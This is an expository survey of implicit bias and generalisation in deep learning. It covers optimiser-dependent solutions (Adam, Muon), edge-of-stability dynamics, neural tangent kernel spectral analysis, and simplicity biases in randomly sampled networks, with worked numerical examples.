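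Arora and colleagues (2019) found that adding layers strengthens the tendency towards low rank, and they doubted that any simple norm could describe this tendency. Razin and Cohen (2020) confirmed their doubt with a 2 × 2 matrix. The training data fix three entries, w₁₂ = w₂₁ = 1 and w₂₂ = 0, and leave w₁₁ free. Every completion has determinant −1, so its two singular values multiply to 1. With w₁₁ = 0, both singular values are 1 and the nuclear norm is 2, the lowest possible. With w₁₁ = 100, they are about 100.01 and 0.01, so the matrix is close to rank one but its nuclear norm is about 50 times as large.

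If a product of matrices is trained in infinitely small steps, starting with balanced layers and a product with positive determinant, the determinant cannot change sign, so w₁₁w₂₂ always exceeds w₁₂w₂₁. As the loss approaches zero, w₁₂w₂₁ approaches 1 and w₂₂ approaches 0, which forces w₁₁ to grow without limit. Every norm of the matrix goes to infinity while its rank effectively falls to one. This refutes the claim that training a product of matrices always minimises some norm of the resulting matrix. It supports low rank as the better description in this case, though a 2 × 2 example cannot show that it always is.

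### What small weights mean for the function

A small norm is a property of the weights, and its meaning for the function depends on the architecture. Savarese and colleagues (2019) worked this out for networks with one input, one hidden layer of ReLU units and no limit on width. A single unit contributes a·max(0, wx + b) to the output. Its graph has one kink, where the slope changes by |aw|. The cost ½(a² + w²) is never less than |aw|, and rescaling a and w until they have equal size makes the two equal. If the cost omits the bias terms, the cheapest network for a given function therefore costs essentially the total change of slope, ∫|f″(x)|dx. (The exact formula takes the larger of this and the absolute value of the sum of the slopes at the two far ends.)

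Any function through the points (0, 0), (1, 0), (2, 1) and (3, 3) has an average slope of 0 between the first two points and 2 between the last two, so its slope must change by at least 2 in total. Joining the points with straight lines achieves this minimum, since the slope rises by 1 at x = 1 and again at x = 2. A detour down to −1 at x = 0.5 would raise the total to 6. The single unit 2·max(0, x − 1.5) also passes through all four points with a total change of 2, but it gives 0 at x = 1.5, where the straight lines give 0.5. Minimizing the norm therefore rules out the detour but does not determine the prediction at x = 1.5.

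Ongie and colleagues (2020) extended the formula to inputs with many dimensions, and Parhi and Nowak (2021) showed that networks of finite width solve the corresponding fitting problems. These theorems describe the fit with the smallest weights, but they don't prove that training finds it. Chizat and Bach (2020) gave a proof of this kind for infinitely wide two-layer networks, showing that gradient descent maximises a margin defined by a norm on functions.

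### Adam, AdamW and Muon

Most large networks are trained with optimisers other than plain gradient descent. Adam, a very common one, keeps a running average of each weight's gradient and divides it by the square root of a running average of the squared gradient. Weights with large and small gradients then move by similar amounts, much as in sign descent. A small constant ε in the denominator prevents division by zero.

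For linear classifiers, theorems about Adam give different answers depending on ε, the small constant added to the denominator of its update. With ε = 0 and a decaying step size, Adam approaches the largest ℓ∞ margin, as sign descent does. With any positive ε, it eventually approaches the largest Euclidean margin, because the gradients shrink until ε dominates the denominator. Fan and Szepesvári (2026), in *On the Two Faces of Adam in Separable Linear Classification*, calculated how long this takes for small ε. If the step size falls as 1/√t, Adam's updates begin to resemble gradient descent after a number of steps proportional to (ln 1/ε)². For ε = 10⁻⁸, the default in PyTorch, that expression is about 340. At this point the classifier still has nearly the largest ℓ∞ margin. The number of steps needed to get close to the Euclidean solution grows as a power of 1/ε, or exponentially if the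 step size falls as 1/t, so an ordinary training run may stop long before it gets there.

Batch size also affects which classifier training approaches. Baek, Song and Yun (2025), in *Implicit Bias of Per-sample Adam on Separable Data*, analysed Adam with ε = 0 and one example per step. They used data in which all the coordinates of an example have the same absolute value, such as (2, 2, 2, −2). Adam then divides every coordinate of its update by the same number, and the classifier approaches the one with the largest Euclidean margin. When each step uses the whole data set, Adam approaches the classifier with the largest ℓ∞ margin on the same data. Signum, a version of sign descent with momentum, keeps its ℓ∞ bias at every batch size if the momentum is high enough.

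For deep networks, Gronich and Vardi proved an ℓ∞ margin result for Adam with ε = 0 that is similar to Lyu and Li's theorem. The proof assumes that the network is homogeneous and smooth, which excludes ordinary ReLU units, and that the weights converge in direction. The learning rate must also fall faster than t^(1/L − 1), which is t^(−2/3) for a network of depth 3.

Engineers often use constant or slowly falling learning rates, and *Watch Your Step* (Gronich and Vardi, 2026) gives a negative result for these. In deep linear networks, if the rate falls more slowly than t^(1/L − 1/2), no squared norm or other non-trivial convex function of the weights describes, for all data sets and starting points, the solution Adam reaches. A constant rate is in this range for every network deeper than two layers. In networks one unit wide, changing only the starting weights moves the final direction continuously.

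This happens because the squared gradients shrink at the same exponential rate at which Adam discounts past ones. Early gradients therefore keep influencing the denominator, which settles into a pattern that depends on the training history. Adam still maximises a margin, but in a weighted Euclidean norm whose weights come from that history. This result describes a completed run but does not help predict the outcome from the architecture, data and optimiser alone.

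Muon is a newer optimiser that treats each weight matrix as a unit. Its idealised form sets all the nonzero singular values of the gradient matrix to one. *From Spectral to Frobenius* and other recent papers credit *Implicit Bias of Spectral Descent and Muon on Multiclass Separable Data* (2025) with the proof that, for linear classifiers, this update leads to the largest margin in the spectral norm (a matrix's largest singular value). Gronich and Vardi extended the result to smooth homogeneous networks.

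The code engineers run only approximates this update, using five rounds of a polynomial formula and a small positive constant. Wu, Mansouri and Zhu (2026), in *From Spectral to Frobenius*, prove that with any fixed number of rounds and a positive constant, Muon's limit for linear classifiers is the same as gradient descent's. Once the gradients are much smaller than the constant, the formula only multiplies them by a fixed number. When the only training example is a 2 × 2 matrix with 2 and 1 on the diagonal, idealised Muon's solution has equal diagonal entries, while gradient descent's has a ratio of 2 to 1. If the constant is zero and the number of rounds is fixed, the limit can differ from both solutions. Like the results for Adam, these describe the limit of infinitely long training.

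Theorems about weight decay show that some optimizers can converge only to solutions whose weights are within a size limit. AdamW is Adam with weight decay, which shrinks the weights slightly at every step, separately from the gradient. Xie and Li (2024) showed that if AdamW converges, it reaches a stationary point of the loss subject to a limit on the size of the largest weight. *Muon Optimizes Under Spectral Norm Constraints* (2025) gives a similar result for Muon with decay coefficient λ, where the spectral norm of each weight matrix may not exceed 1/λ (10 for λ = 0.1). Each Muon update has a spectral norm of at most one before scaling by the learning rate, so decay outweighs the update whenever the matrix's norm is above 1/λ.

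### Whether the optimiser changes the learned function

Experiments confirm that the choice of optimiser can change the function a network learns, though the direction of the difference depends on the data. In *The Rich and the Simple*, Vasudeva, Lee and colleagues (2025) trained two-layer ReLU networks on clusters of points that are best separated by a bent boundary. Gradient descent aligned all the units with a single axis and produced a straight boundary, while Adam used both axes and produced a bent boundary closer to the best one. The researchers proved a version of this for Adam without momentum, which reduces to sign descent. They also trained networks on handwritten digits with a coloured patch that predicted the label. Adam generalised better than stochastic gradient descent on a test set that reversed the link between patch and label.

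Dragutinović, Zhang and Ranganath (2026), in *To Use or not to Use Muon*, found cases where stochastic gradient descent did better than Muon. They added a bright pixel to each training digit, whose position revealed the label. When the digit and the pixel disagreed at test time, networks trained with stochastic gradient descent more often predicted the label indicated by the digit, while those trained with Muon more often predicted the one indicated by the pixel. When the pixel was made brighter in training, the advantage reversed, and Muon did better on images without the pixel. Neither optimiser is therefore generally more resistant to misleading features.

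Their other experiment used a small linear network with seven input sources and seven output channels. For every pair of source and channel, the task was to map four symbols to the same four vectors, but training covered only 14 of the 49 pairs. Stochastic gradient descent learned a shared rule that also worked on the 35 unseen pairs. A simplified form of Muon fitted the training pairs perfectly but failed on the others. The hidden layer it produced had an effective rank much higher than the four that the task required.

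*Same Error, Different Function* (2026) reports a similar divergence on financial time series, where optimisers with statistically indistinguishable test losses selected different functions. Similar test errors therefore do not show that two networks learned the same function, which limits what can be concluded from the experiments that Valle Pérez and colleagues cited, in which plain and stochastic gradient descent generalised almost equally well. *Optimizers Qualitatively Alter Solutions And We Should Leverage This* (2025) argues that researchers should choose optimisers partly for the kind of solution they produce, as they already do with architectures.

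### Large steps and the curvature penalty

Many of these theorems assume small or shrinking steps, but larger steps create their own bias. On a one-dimensional loss ½Sw², where S is the curvature, a gradient step of size η multiplies w by 1 − ηS. If S is greater than 2/η, each step overshoots by more than the last and w diverges. With η = 0.01, this happens when the curvature is above 200.

Sharpness is the curvature of the loss in the direction where it curves most. Cohen and colleagues (2021) found that when gradient descent uses the full data set, sharpness tends to rise to about 2/η, where η is the learning rate, and then stay near that value. The weights oscillate across the sharp direction, and the loss fluctuates in the short term but keeps falling in the long term. Cohen and colleagues called this the edge of stability.

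The oscillation has a systematic effect. Suppose a weight alternates between w + δ and w − δ. The average of the two gradients is approximately

L′(w) + ½δ²L‴(w),

which is the gradient of L(w) + ½δ²L″(w). Since L″ is the curvature, the weight moves on average as if the loss included a penalty on curvature. *Understanding Optimization in Deep Learning with Central Flows* (2024) extends this calculation to networks with any number of oscillating directions. The result is the central flow, a smooth path that stayed close to the actual weights in experiments. When no direction is at the edge, the penalty disappears. The step size, which made no difference to the solution of the one-equation problem, now limits how sharp a solution can be.

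The evidence for the central flow is mainly experimental. *The Multiple Timescales of Gradient Descent on the Edge of Stability* (2026) calls the original derivation heuristic and derives the flow as a formal limit of gradient descent in one particular regime. *The Origin of Edge of Stability* (2026) proves, under conditions on the loss and the training path, that a weighted average of the curvature along the path converges to 2/η. *Edge Flow* (2026) proposes an alternative smooth model, but in its experiments sharpness settled somewhat above 2/η once several directions had reached the edge.

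### Flatness and test error

Large steps may favour flat solutions, and some evidence suggests that flat solutions generalise better. This evidence includes PAC-Bayes bounds and the large comparison by Jiang and colleagues. Early experiments also linked training with large batches to sharper solutions and a larger generalisation gap. But *Do Deep Networks Forget Initialization?* (2026) reports that other researchers argued that the number of updates and an early phase with a high learning rate were central to closing the gap.

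A more basic difficulty is that sharpness can change while the function stays the same. For example, suppose a single ReLU unit with output a·max(0, wx) is trained on the input 1 with label 1 and loss ½(aw − 1)². All positive values of a and w with aw = 1 fit the example and give the same function on all inputs. The sharpness at such a solution is a² + w², which is 2 for a = w = 1 and 100.01 for a = 10 and w = 0.1. A step size of 0.1 would make the second solution unstable, because its sharpness is above 2/0.1 = 20, but the first solution makes the same predictions. Dinh and colleagues (2017) used such rescaling to show that very sharp solutions can generalise as well as flat ones.

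Measures that correct for rescaling avoid this objection, but they have not been reliable either, like the measures that *In Search of Robust Measures of Generalization* examined. Andriushchenko and colleagues (2023) tested the corrected measures on image and language networks and found that they often reflected settings such as the learning rate better than they predicted generalisation. Flatness is a useful clue when comparing networks with similar architectures and training, but it does not guarantee low test error.

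### From solvable models to trained networks

*There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (Simon, Kunin and colleagues, 2026) compares solvable models to the harmonic oscillator, a simple system whose exact solution helps physicists understand more complicated ones. A solvable model can establish a cause because one factor can be varied while everything else stays fixed. In the one-equation problem, the three predictions at (1, 0) can differ only because of the training method. A single solvable case can also refute a general claim, as Razin and Cohen showed with their matrix.

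Solvable models also suggest useful hypotheses about larger networks. In linear networks, gradient descent learns strong patterns before weak ones, while simplified Muon learns them all at the same rate. Dragutinović and colleagues used the theoretical curves to predict how much a convolutional network would rely on the digit and on the pixel during training. The measured curves had a similar shape, but the researchers had to choose the strengths of the two features by hand, so the linear theory cannot be used to calculate a real network's behaviour in advance.

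The assumptions behind these theorems often fail in practice. Maximum-margin results require data that the model can separate, so that the loss can approach zero. In ordinary text, the same opening words can have different continuations, so a language model's loss on such examples cannot approach zero. For ReLU networks trained with squared error, Vardi and Shamir (2021) proved limits on what any formula for the implicit bias can achieve. Simon and colleagues expect solvable models to become part of a broader theory, but they acknowledge that each current non-linear model covers only part of the learning process and that "no unified framework has emerged".

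## Exact calculations for very wide networks and the order of learning

The mathematics of training is simpler when a network's hidden layers are extremely wide. In the limit of infinite width, with suitable starting weights, researchers can calculate the function that gradient descent learns, even though the network is non-linear in its inputs. The calculation also gives the order in which the network learns the parts of its target function and an estimate of its error on new data.

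### The neural tangent kernel

Suppose a network with one hidden layer adds up the outputs of m units and divides the sum by √m. To change the network's output by 1, training only has to shift each unit's output by 1/√m in the right direction, because m × (1/√m) × (1/√m) = 1. With a million units, each one shifts by about a thousandth. So after training, each unit responds to inputs almost exactly as it did before, even though the network computes a different function.

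When the weights move this little, the output is almost a linear function of the change in the weights:

f(x; θ) ≈ f(x; θ₀) + ∇f(x; θ₀) · (θ − θ₀).

Here θ₀ stands for the starting weights, and ∇f(x; θ₀) lists how fast the output at input x changes with each weight. A gradient step on a training example x′ moves the weights along ∇f(x′; θ₀), so it changes the output at any other input x in proportion to

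K(x, x′) = ∇f(x; θ₀) · ∇f(x′; θ₀).

Jacot and colleagues introduced this function in 2018 as the neural tangent kernel. It measures how much the prediction at x shifts when the network learns the label of x′. For the two-weight model w₁x₁ + w₂x₂, the gradient is the input, so K is the dot product of the two inputs. The training example (1, 2) has a kernel value of 5 with itself and 1 with the input (1, 0). When gradient descent raises the prediction at (1, 2) from 0 to 5, it therefore raises the prediction at (1, 0) from 0 to 1, as it did in the one-equation problem.

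Training in which K stays almost fixed is called the kernel regime, or "lazy" training by many researchers. With squared error and small steps, a network in this regime makes the same predictions as kernel regression, an older statistical method. Kernel regression predicts the output at a new input as a weighted sum of that input's kernel values with the training inputs, with weights found by solving one set of linear equations. An optional penalty, called the ridge, stops the method from fitting the training labels exactly.

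### Components and their speeds

A kernel splits any target function into components. Given a distribution of inputs,

K(x, x′) = λ₁φ₁(x)φ₁(x′) + λ₂φ₂(x)φ₂(x′) + …

Each eigenfunction φᵢ is a fixed pattern over the inputs, uncorrelated with the others, and each eigenvalue λᵢ is at least zero. The target is a sum of these patterns with coefficients vᵢ. In *Towards Understanding the Spectral Bias of Deep Learning*, Cao, Fang and colleagues (2019) prove that the network learns each pattern separately, at a speed set by its eigenvalue.

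With small steps and plenty of data, the share of component i still missing after training time t is e^(−λᵢt). If two components have eigenvalues 1 and 0.01, then at t = 4.6 the first has 1 per cent of its error left and the second has about 95 per cent. The second needs a hundred times as long to reach 1 per cent. For inputs spread evenly over a sphere, the eigenfunctions are spherical harmonics, which resemble sine waves, and Cao and colleagues show that the network learns the slowly varying ones more easily. Researchers call this tendency spectral bias.

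The eigenvalues also determine which function a fully trained network computes. Because gradient descent on a model that is linear in its weights ends at the solution nearest to the starting point, a very wide network whose initial output is zero learns the function that fits the data with the smallest value of

c₁²/λ₁ + c₂²/λ₂ + …,

where cᵢ is the function's coefficient on φᵢ. Using a component with eigenvalue 0.01 costs a hundred times as much as using one with eigenvalue 1. The kernel regime therefore has an exact measure of simplicity, which depends on the architecture and on the distribution of inputs.

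### Expected error, component by component

Canatar, Bordelon and Pehlevan (2020), in *Spectral Bias and Task-Model Alignment Explain Generalization in Kernel Regression*, used methods from statistical physics to derive a formula for the average test error of kernel regression. Simon, Dickens and colleagues (2021), in *The Eigenlearning Framework*, found a simpler derivation and a simpler way to read the result. They define the learnability of a component, a number from 0 to 1 that gives the average share of it that the method recovers from n training examples:

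Lᵢ = λᵢ / (λᵢ + κ).

Without a ridge, κ is the number that makes all the learnabilities add up to n. The expected squared error on new data is then

E₀ × [ (1 − L₁)²v₁² + (1 − L₂)²v₂² + … + σ² ], with E₀ = n / (n − L₁² − L₂² − …).

Here σ² is the variance of the noise in the labels, and E₀ is the factor by which fitting noise raises the error.

For example, suppose ten strong components have eigenvalue 1 and a hundred weak ones have eigenvalue 0.01. The table gives the results for a noiseless target that consists of a single component with coefficient 1. Always predicting zero would give an error of 1.

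| Training examples | Learnability of each strong component | Learnability of each weak component | Error on a strong target | Error on a weak target | Noise factor E₀ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.73 | 0.03 | 0.16 | 2.08 | 2.2 |
| 50 | 0.99 | 0.40 | 0.0004 | 0.74 | 2.1 |
| 100 | 1.00 | 0.90 | 0.00001 | 0.11 | 11.1 |

With ten examples, the strong components take up 7.3 of the ten available units of learnability. The error on a weak target is then 2.08, higher than with no data, because the method fits the weak pattern with a mixture of strong ones. With 100 examples, the error on the weak target is low, but the method multiplies any label noise by 11. This factor grows without limit as the number of examples approaches 110, the number of components. This is the peak in double descent, and a suitable ridge penalty removes it.

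Simon, Dickens and colleagues prove that, without a ridge, the learnabilities add up to exactly n for every kernel and every complete set of mutually uncorrelated functions of unit size. On the 0-to-18 problem, with 19 equally likely inputs, such a set has 19 members. Three observations therefore give an average learnability of 3/19, and a kernel can do better on some members only by doing worse on others. This result is more informative than Wolpert's no-free-lunch result because the average is over 19 functions instead of all possible ones.

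The budget also implies that some short rules take a very large number of examples to learn. One is parity (whether an odd number of d yes-or-no inputs are "yes"). Simon, Dickens and colleagues prove that, for odd d and n training examples, the error on parity is at least (1 − n/2^(d−1))² for any kernel that is unaffected by rotating the inputs, including the neural tangent kernel of a fully connected network. With 21 inputs and 100,000 examples, the bound is 82 per cent of the error from always predicting zero. A person can state parity in one sentence, so spectral bias is not a preference for rules with short descriptions.

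The error formula is less well established than the budget, because its derivation assumes that replacing the kernel's features with independent random ones does not change the error. The evidence for this assumption is mainly experimental.

### How closely the formula matches trained networks

Simon, Dickens and colleagues tested their predictions on fully connected ReLU networks with four hidden layers of 500 units. The targets included eigenfunctions on artificial data and two-class problems from MNIST and CIFAR-10. The predicted learnabilities and errors were close to the measured ones in every case. In one experiment, agreement remained good even at a width of 20 units. They did not test large data sets or convolutional kernels, which take a lot of computation.

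Canatar and colleagues used kernel regression itself for most of their tests on real images, and the formula predicted its errors very accurately. In one comparison, telling the digits 0 and 1 apart took fewer examples than telling 8 and 9 apart, although the kernel had almost the same eigenvalues on both data sets. The kernel's strongest components made up more of the 0-or-1 target. They call this match between target and kernel "task-model alignment". Their test with a trained network used 50,000 hidden units, 25-dimensional artificial inputs and a linear target. The formula was accurate up to a certain number of examples, then failed because the network was no longer wide enough relative to the data.

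The same mathematics links training time to the amount of data. Experiments in 2020 found that a network's test error after a given number of steps hardly depends on the size of the training set until the network can fit the whole set. Simon, Dickens and colleagues explain this "deep bootstrap" by treating early stopping as a ridge penalty. Early in training, κ is about 1/t regardless of the number of examples, so only further training makes more components learnable. Later, κ reaches a minimum set by the number of examples, and only more data helps. They measured this pattern in a convolutional network on CIFAR-10 and reproduced it with kernel regression on two classes of MNIST.

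### Low frequencies first

Other researchers have measured the order of learning directly, in networks that need not be in the kernel regime. In *On the Spectral Bias of Neural Networks*, Rahaman, Baratin and colleagues (2018) trained a ReLU network with six layers of 256 units on a sum of ten sine waves, with frequencies of 5, 10 and so on up to 50, sampled at 200 evenly spaced points. The network fitted the low frequencies first, even when the amplitudes rose from 0.1 for the lowest frequency to 1 for the highest, so the order did not depend on which waves contributed most to the loss.

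This is harder to measure for images because they have hundreds of dimensions. *Frequency Principle* (2019) analysed frequencies along one direction through the data and found the same order in a fully connected network on MNIST and a convolutional one on CIFAR-10. Low frequencies are also the strongest along that direction in both data sets, so we can't tell from these results alone whether the networks favour low frequencies or strong signals. *Training behavior of deep neural network in frequency domain* (2018) had limited the claim to targets that low frequencies dominate. *Theory of the Frequency Principle for General Deep Neural Networks* (2019) later proved that low frequencies account for most of the change in squared error at the start and end of training.

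Rahaman and colleagues tested the order of learning on high-dimensional inputs indirectly, by adding a wave to the target values for MNIST digits. A low-frequency wave made the network less accurate on the true labels. With a high-frequency wave, the error on the true labels first fell and then rose, because the network fitted the digits before the wave. Stopping training when this error was lowest would therefore have kept the network from fitting most of the added noise.

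However, a function's frequency does not always predict how easily a network learns it. Rahaman and colleagues also found that high frequencies become easier to learn when the data lie on a curve or surface with a complicated shape. For instance, labels may alternate rapidly along a zigzag line even though a single straight boundary separates them in the plane.

### Linear functions and simple statistics first

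Nakkiran, Kaplun and colleagues (2019), in *SGD on Neural Networks Learns Functions of Increasing Complexity*, used linear classifiers as their standard of simplicity. They asked how much of a network's early success a linear classifier could account for, and measured this by

I(F; Y) − I(F; Y | L).

I(F; Y) is the mutual information between the network's predictions F and the labels Y, or how much knowing F reduces uncertainty about Y. The second term is how much F still reduces that uncertainty once the linear classifier's predictions L are known. If the difference equals I(F; Y), the linear classifier accounts for all of the network's success.

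In one task, the network had to tell the first five CIFAR-10 classes from the last five. When it had just reached the accuracy of the best linear classifier, a linear classifier accounted for 80 per cent of its performance. A random classifier with the same accuracy would have accounted for 31 per cent. The comparison somewhat favours the linear explanation, because for this task the researchers searched for the linear classifier that agreed best with the network. As training continued, the network learned non-linear patterns but kept the part of its performance that the linear classifier explained, even after it had fitted every training example. The result concerns the network's predictions on typical inputs, and Nakkiran and colleagues point out that its decision boundary may be complicated at every stage.

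Other work describes the order of learning in terms of statistics of the data. The average brightness of each pixel in a class is a simple statistic, the correlation between two pixels is more complex, and relations among many pixels are more complex still. *Neural networks trained with SGD learn distributions of increasing complexity* (2022) and *Neural Networks Learn Statistics of Increasing Complexity* (Belrose and colleagues, 2024) both argue that networks learn simpler statistics first. *Early learning of the optimal constant solution in neural networks and humans* (2024) adds an even earlier stage, in which the network gives the same output for every input, the one that works best across all of them.

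In all these experiments, networks learn simpler patterns first, but simplicity is measured in different ways, by frequency, linearity or the order of a statistic. For a fully connected network and data on a sphere, the three measures nearly coincide, because linear functions are also the non-constant functions that vary most slowly. On other data the measures can differ, as with the zigzag line.

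### When the kernel changes

The kernel regime depends on how one scales the network. If the output layer divides the sum by m instead of √m, each unit's contribution must change by about 1 to move the output by 1, since m × (1/m) × 1 = 1. The units then respond differently to inputs after training, so the kernel and its eigenfunctions change. This is the feature-learning regime, also called "rich" training.

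The scale of the output also matters in networks of finite width. Simon, Kunin and colleagues repeated an experiment in which a network of 200 ReLU units learned to imitate one with three. When they multiplied the output by 30, the loss fell but the weights barely moved. When they multiplied it by 0.1, the weights grew and clustered around the directions of the three target units. Calculations with a fixed kernel often overestimate how much data a network needs when it learns features in this way.

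Because its kernel changes during training, a deep linear network learns a pattern faster when the pattern is stronger in the target. Suppose a pattern has strength s in the target and current strength a in a two-layer linear network. With balanced layers and uncorrelated inputs of equal variance, a grows at the rate 2a(s − a). If two patterns have target strengths 2 and 1 and both start at 0.001, the weaker one has reached only about 4 per cent of its final strength when the stronger one is half learned. A single-layer linear model would learn both at the same relative speed, because with a fixed kernel the speed depends on the inputs and not on the target.

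With non-linear units, learning one part of the target can make another part easier to learn. Abbe, Boix-Adserà and Misiakiewicz (2023), in *SGD learning on neural networks*, analyse targets that depend on only a few of d inputs. Their measure, the leap, is roughly the largest number of new inputs the network must learn at once. If every input is +1 or −1, the target x₁x₂x₃ has a leap of 3, while x₁ + x₁x₂ + x₁x₂x₃ has a leap of 1 because each term adds one input to those before it. They conjecture that the number of training steps grows like d^max(leap, 2), ignoring logarithmic factors. For d = 100, this is about a million for x₁x₂x₃ and ten thousand for the three-term sum.

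The easier terms do not help a fixed kernel learn the harder ones. With 100 inputs, there are 161,700 products of three different inputs, and a rotation-invariant kernel gives all of them the same eigenvalue. By the budget theorem, each product therefore has a learnability of at most 0.06 with 10,000 examples, whether or not x₁ and x₁x₂ are also in the target. Abbe and colleagues prove a version of their conjecture for two-layer networks with Gaussian inputs, under technical conditions on the training procedure. In their analysis, the network learns the relevant inputs in sequence, with a long plateau in the loss before it learns each one.

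Grokking departs further from the kernel picture. In grokking, a network fits all its training examples long before its test error falls. Researchers usually study it in small networks that learn modular arithmetic, such as addition in which only the remainder counts. With a fixed kernel and no ridge, predictions stop changing at every input once the squared training error reaches zero, so any later improvement must come from something this calculation omits, such as a changing kernel or a penalty on the weights. Grokking also limits the conclusions one can draw from the order-of-learning experiments, because a network can learn the generalising rule last.

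Simon, Kunin and colleagues list several recent calculations that allow the features to change. For two-layer networks whose units square their inputs, work published in 2025 describes the whole course of training and how the error falls with more data. Other results cover targets that depend on a few directions in the input space, for which networks provably need fewer examples than any kernel method. All of these results rely on strong assumptions about the data.

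### Fixed kernels and fine-tuned language models

Fixed kernels may still describe some large networks. Simon, Kunin and colleagues cite evidence that language models stay close to the kernel regime during fine-tuning, a short period of further training on a new task. If so, a kernel calculation could predict how a fine-tuned model generalises, as well as how often it is wrong.

*A mathematical theory of balancing relational generalization and memorization* (Cheng and Lippl, 2026) gives such a calculation. A learner sees pairs of neighbouring items from a ranking, such as A > B and B > C, plus one pair that contradicts the ranking, and has to compare pairs it has not seen. With seven items, for example, the learner might see C > D, D > E and also E > C, and the test is whether it still concludes that B > F.

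Cheng and Lippl solve this exactly for kernels in which the similarity of two pairs depends only on whether they share an item. The model gives each item a rank rⱼ. For an unseen pair its output is rⱼ − rₖ, and a positive output means that item j comes out ahead. For a training pair with label y (+1 or −1), the output is

m·y + (1 − m)(rⱼ − rₖ), with m = α / (α + 1/c).

α measures how much the kernel treats a pair as a unit rather than as two separate items. A larger c means a weaker ridge penalty. At α = 0, the model generalises by rank but cannot memorise the exception. At α = 1, it memorises every training pair but learns nothing about other pairs. For a one-layer ReLU network, α is about 0.15, so with c = 20 the memorised label has a weight of 0.75.

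At intermediate values, fitting the exception distorts the ranks. They typically rise from C to E instead of falling, so F can rank above B. Cheng and Lippl report that fine-tuned language models mostly followed the ranking but made the kind of systematic mistakes the theory predicts. The theory predicts generalisation strategy, but only for one artificial task with a very regular structure.

### Learning mechanics

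In April 2026, Simon, Kunin and colleagues proposed the name "learning mechanics" for a research programme that would bring such calculations together. The programme includes solvable models, infinite-width limits and regularities found by experiment, such as the edge of stability. It aims to predict average behaviour accurately, whereas statistical learning theory mostly proves worst-case bounds. For example, the component formula gives the expected error for one kernel, one input distribution and one target, so it can be much closer to the measured error than a worst-case bound. However, it is not a guarantee, and an experiment can refute it.

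Much of this work relies on the idea that a practical network roughly approximates an infinitely large one, which Simon, Kunin and colleagues call the Discretization Hypothesis. They regard it as unproven and say that a benefit of finite size that researchers could not obtain in any other way would count against it. The study of infinite width has already produced rules for scaling the weights and learning rate in the feature-learning regime, which let engineers tune a small network and reuse the settings on a much wider one.

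One of the programme's open questions is "Does deep learning implicitly minimize some notion of functional complexity?" In the kernel regime it does, and the complexity is the sum of cᵢ²/λᵢ. Simon, Kunin and colleagues write that researchers have characterised the bias precisely only in such special settings. Their candidates for a general measure include the size of the weights, the size of the smallest logic circuit that computes the function, and Kolmogorov complexity, which is the length of the shortest program that computes it. They leave open whether deep learning minimises any of these exactly, approximately or only in certain limits.

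### The spectral account and the four tests

The architecture, the scale of the starting weights and the distribution of inputs exactly determine the eigenvalues of the infinite-width kernel. The spectral account relates these eigenvalues to how well the network learns. Its budget theorem is rigorous. Its error formula is not fully proved, but it has predicted test error far more accurately than any generalisation bound, and the same equations also give the average function that the network learns.

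Measuring the eigenvalues is harder. Researchers can estimate them from a sample of inputs, but a kernel for 50,000 images has 2.5 billion entries, and each entry requires the network's gradients at two images. For networks that learn features, the kernel at the start of training no longer determines the result, and the final kernel is available only after training.

The account is weakest at generalising across architectures and optimisers. Every architecture has a neural tangent kernel, but the formula applies only while that kernel stays nearly fixed. The formula also assumes gradient descent with small steps and squared error. Adam and sign descent reach different solutions from gradient descent even in linear models, so the kernel's eigenvalues would not predict what they learn.

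## Experiments that sample networks at random

The eigenvalues of a kernel describe the bias of very wide networks. Researchers can measure bias more directly, at any width and without training, by drawing a network's weights at random, recording which function the network computes and repeating this millions of times. If some functions come up far more often than others, the architecture and the distribution of weights make them more likely even before training. This leaves open whether trained networks favour the same functions.

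### Functions of seven inputs

Two networks compute the same function only if they agree on every possible input, so the experiment needs a small set of possible inputs. Valle Pérez and colleagues used seven yes-or-no variables, which have 128 combinations. A function gives a yes or a no for each combination, so there are 2¹²⁸ functions, or about 3.4 × 10³⁸. If all were equally likely, even ten billion draws would almost certainly not produce the same function twice.

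Their network had two hidden layers of 40 ReLU units and could express almost all of these functions. They drew ten billion weight settings for one distribution and ten million for several others. Some functions came up repeatedly, and the frequencies closely followed Zipf's law, under which the r-th most common function has a probability of about 1/(88.7r), where 88.7 is the natural logarithm of the number of functions. The most common function would therefore appear once in about 89 draws, and the thousandth once in about 89,000.

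Ten billion draws can reveal probabilities down to about one in ten billion, so the observed range covers roughly eight orders of magnitude. Valle Pérez and colleagues also give a range of 39 orders of magnitude, but this is an extrapolation that assumes Zipf's law holds down to the rarest function.

To see what the common functions shared, they wrote each function as a string of 128 bits, listing its outputs in a fixed order of inputs, and calculated the string's Lempel–Ziv complexity. This measure is related to the method behind zip files and is low when a string mostly repeats earlier patterns. For example, it is low for a function that copies the first input, which gives 64 zeros followed by 64 ones, and for one that copies the last input, which gives 0101 and so on. In a sample of 100 million draws, all the high-probability functions had low complexity, as a general bound linking probability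 to complexity predicts.

Other measures of complexity, including the size of the smallest logical expression for the function, also correlated with probability. The measures sometimes differed on which functions are simple, and Valle Pérez and colleagues leave open which one best captures regularity in real data.

They also found the pattern in a four-layer convolutional network, treating its labels for 1,000 CIFAR-10 images as the function. Here they measured complexity by the critical sample ratio, the share of images for which a small change in the pixels can change the label. They approximated the probabilities because no realistic number of draws would produce the same 1,000 labels twice.

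### Changing the prior

These correlations do not show that the bias of random networks causes trained networks to generalise, because some other property of the networks could be responsible. Mingard, Rees and colleagues tested whether the bias is the cause by changing the prior in *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor* (2025), the journal version of their 2023 preprint. They used ten-layer tanh networks, whose bias depends on the spread of the random weights.

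Even if each simple function is more probable than each complex one, a random network can still be likely to compute a complex function, because complex functions are far more numerous. Each additional bit of complexity roughly doubles the number of functions. If it also halves the probability of each one, the two effects cancel, and a random network is about equally likely to have any level of complexity. If it instead multiplies each function's probability by 2^(−0.8), or about 0.57, the total probability at each level of complexity grows by 15 per cent per bit. Over 100 bits it grows about a millionfold, so nearly all random networks compute complex functions.

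Mingard and colleagues found that a network with a weight spread of 1 was almost equally likely to produce a function at any level of complexity. With a spread of 8, the simplest functions were still about 10²⁵ times as probable as the average function, but most sampled functions were complex because there were so many more of them. After training on 64 of the 128 inputs, the network with a spread of 1 typically learned functions simpler than the target, while the network with a spread of 8 typically learned more complex ones. The network with a spread of 8 made more mistakes on simple targets, and both did badly on very complex ones.

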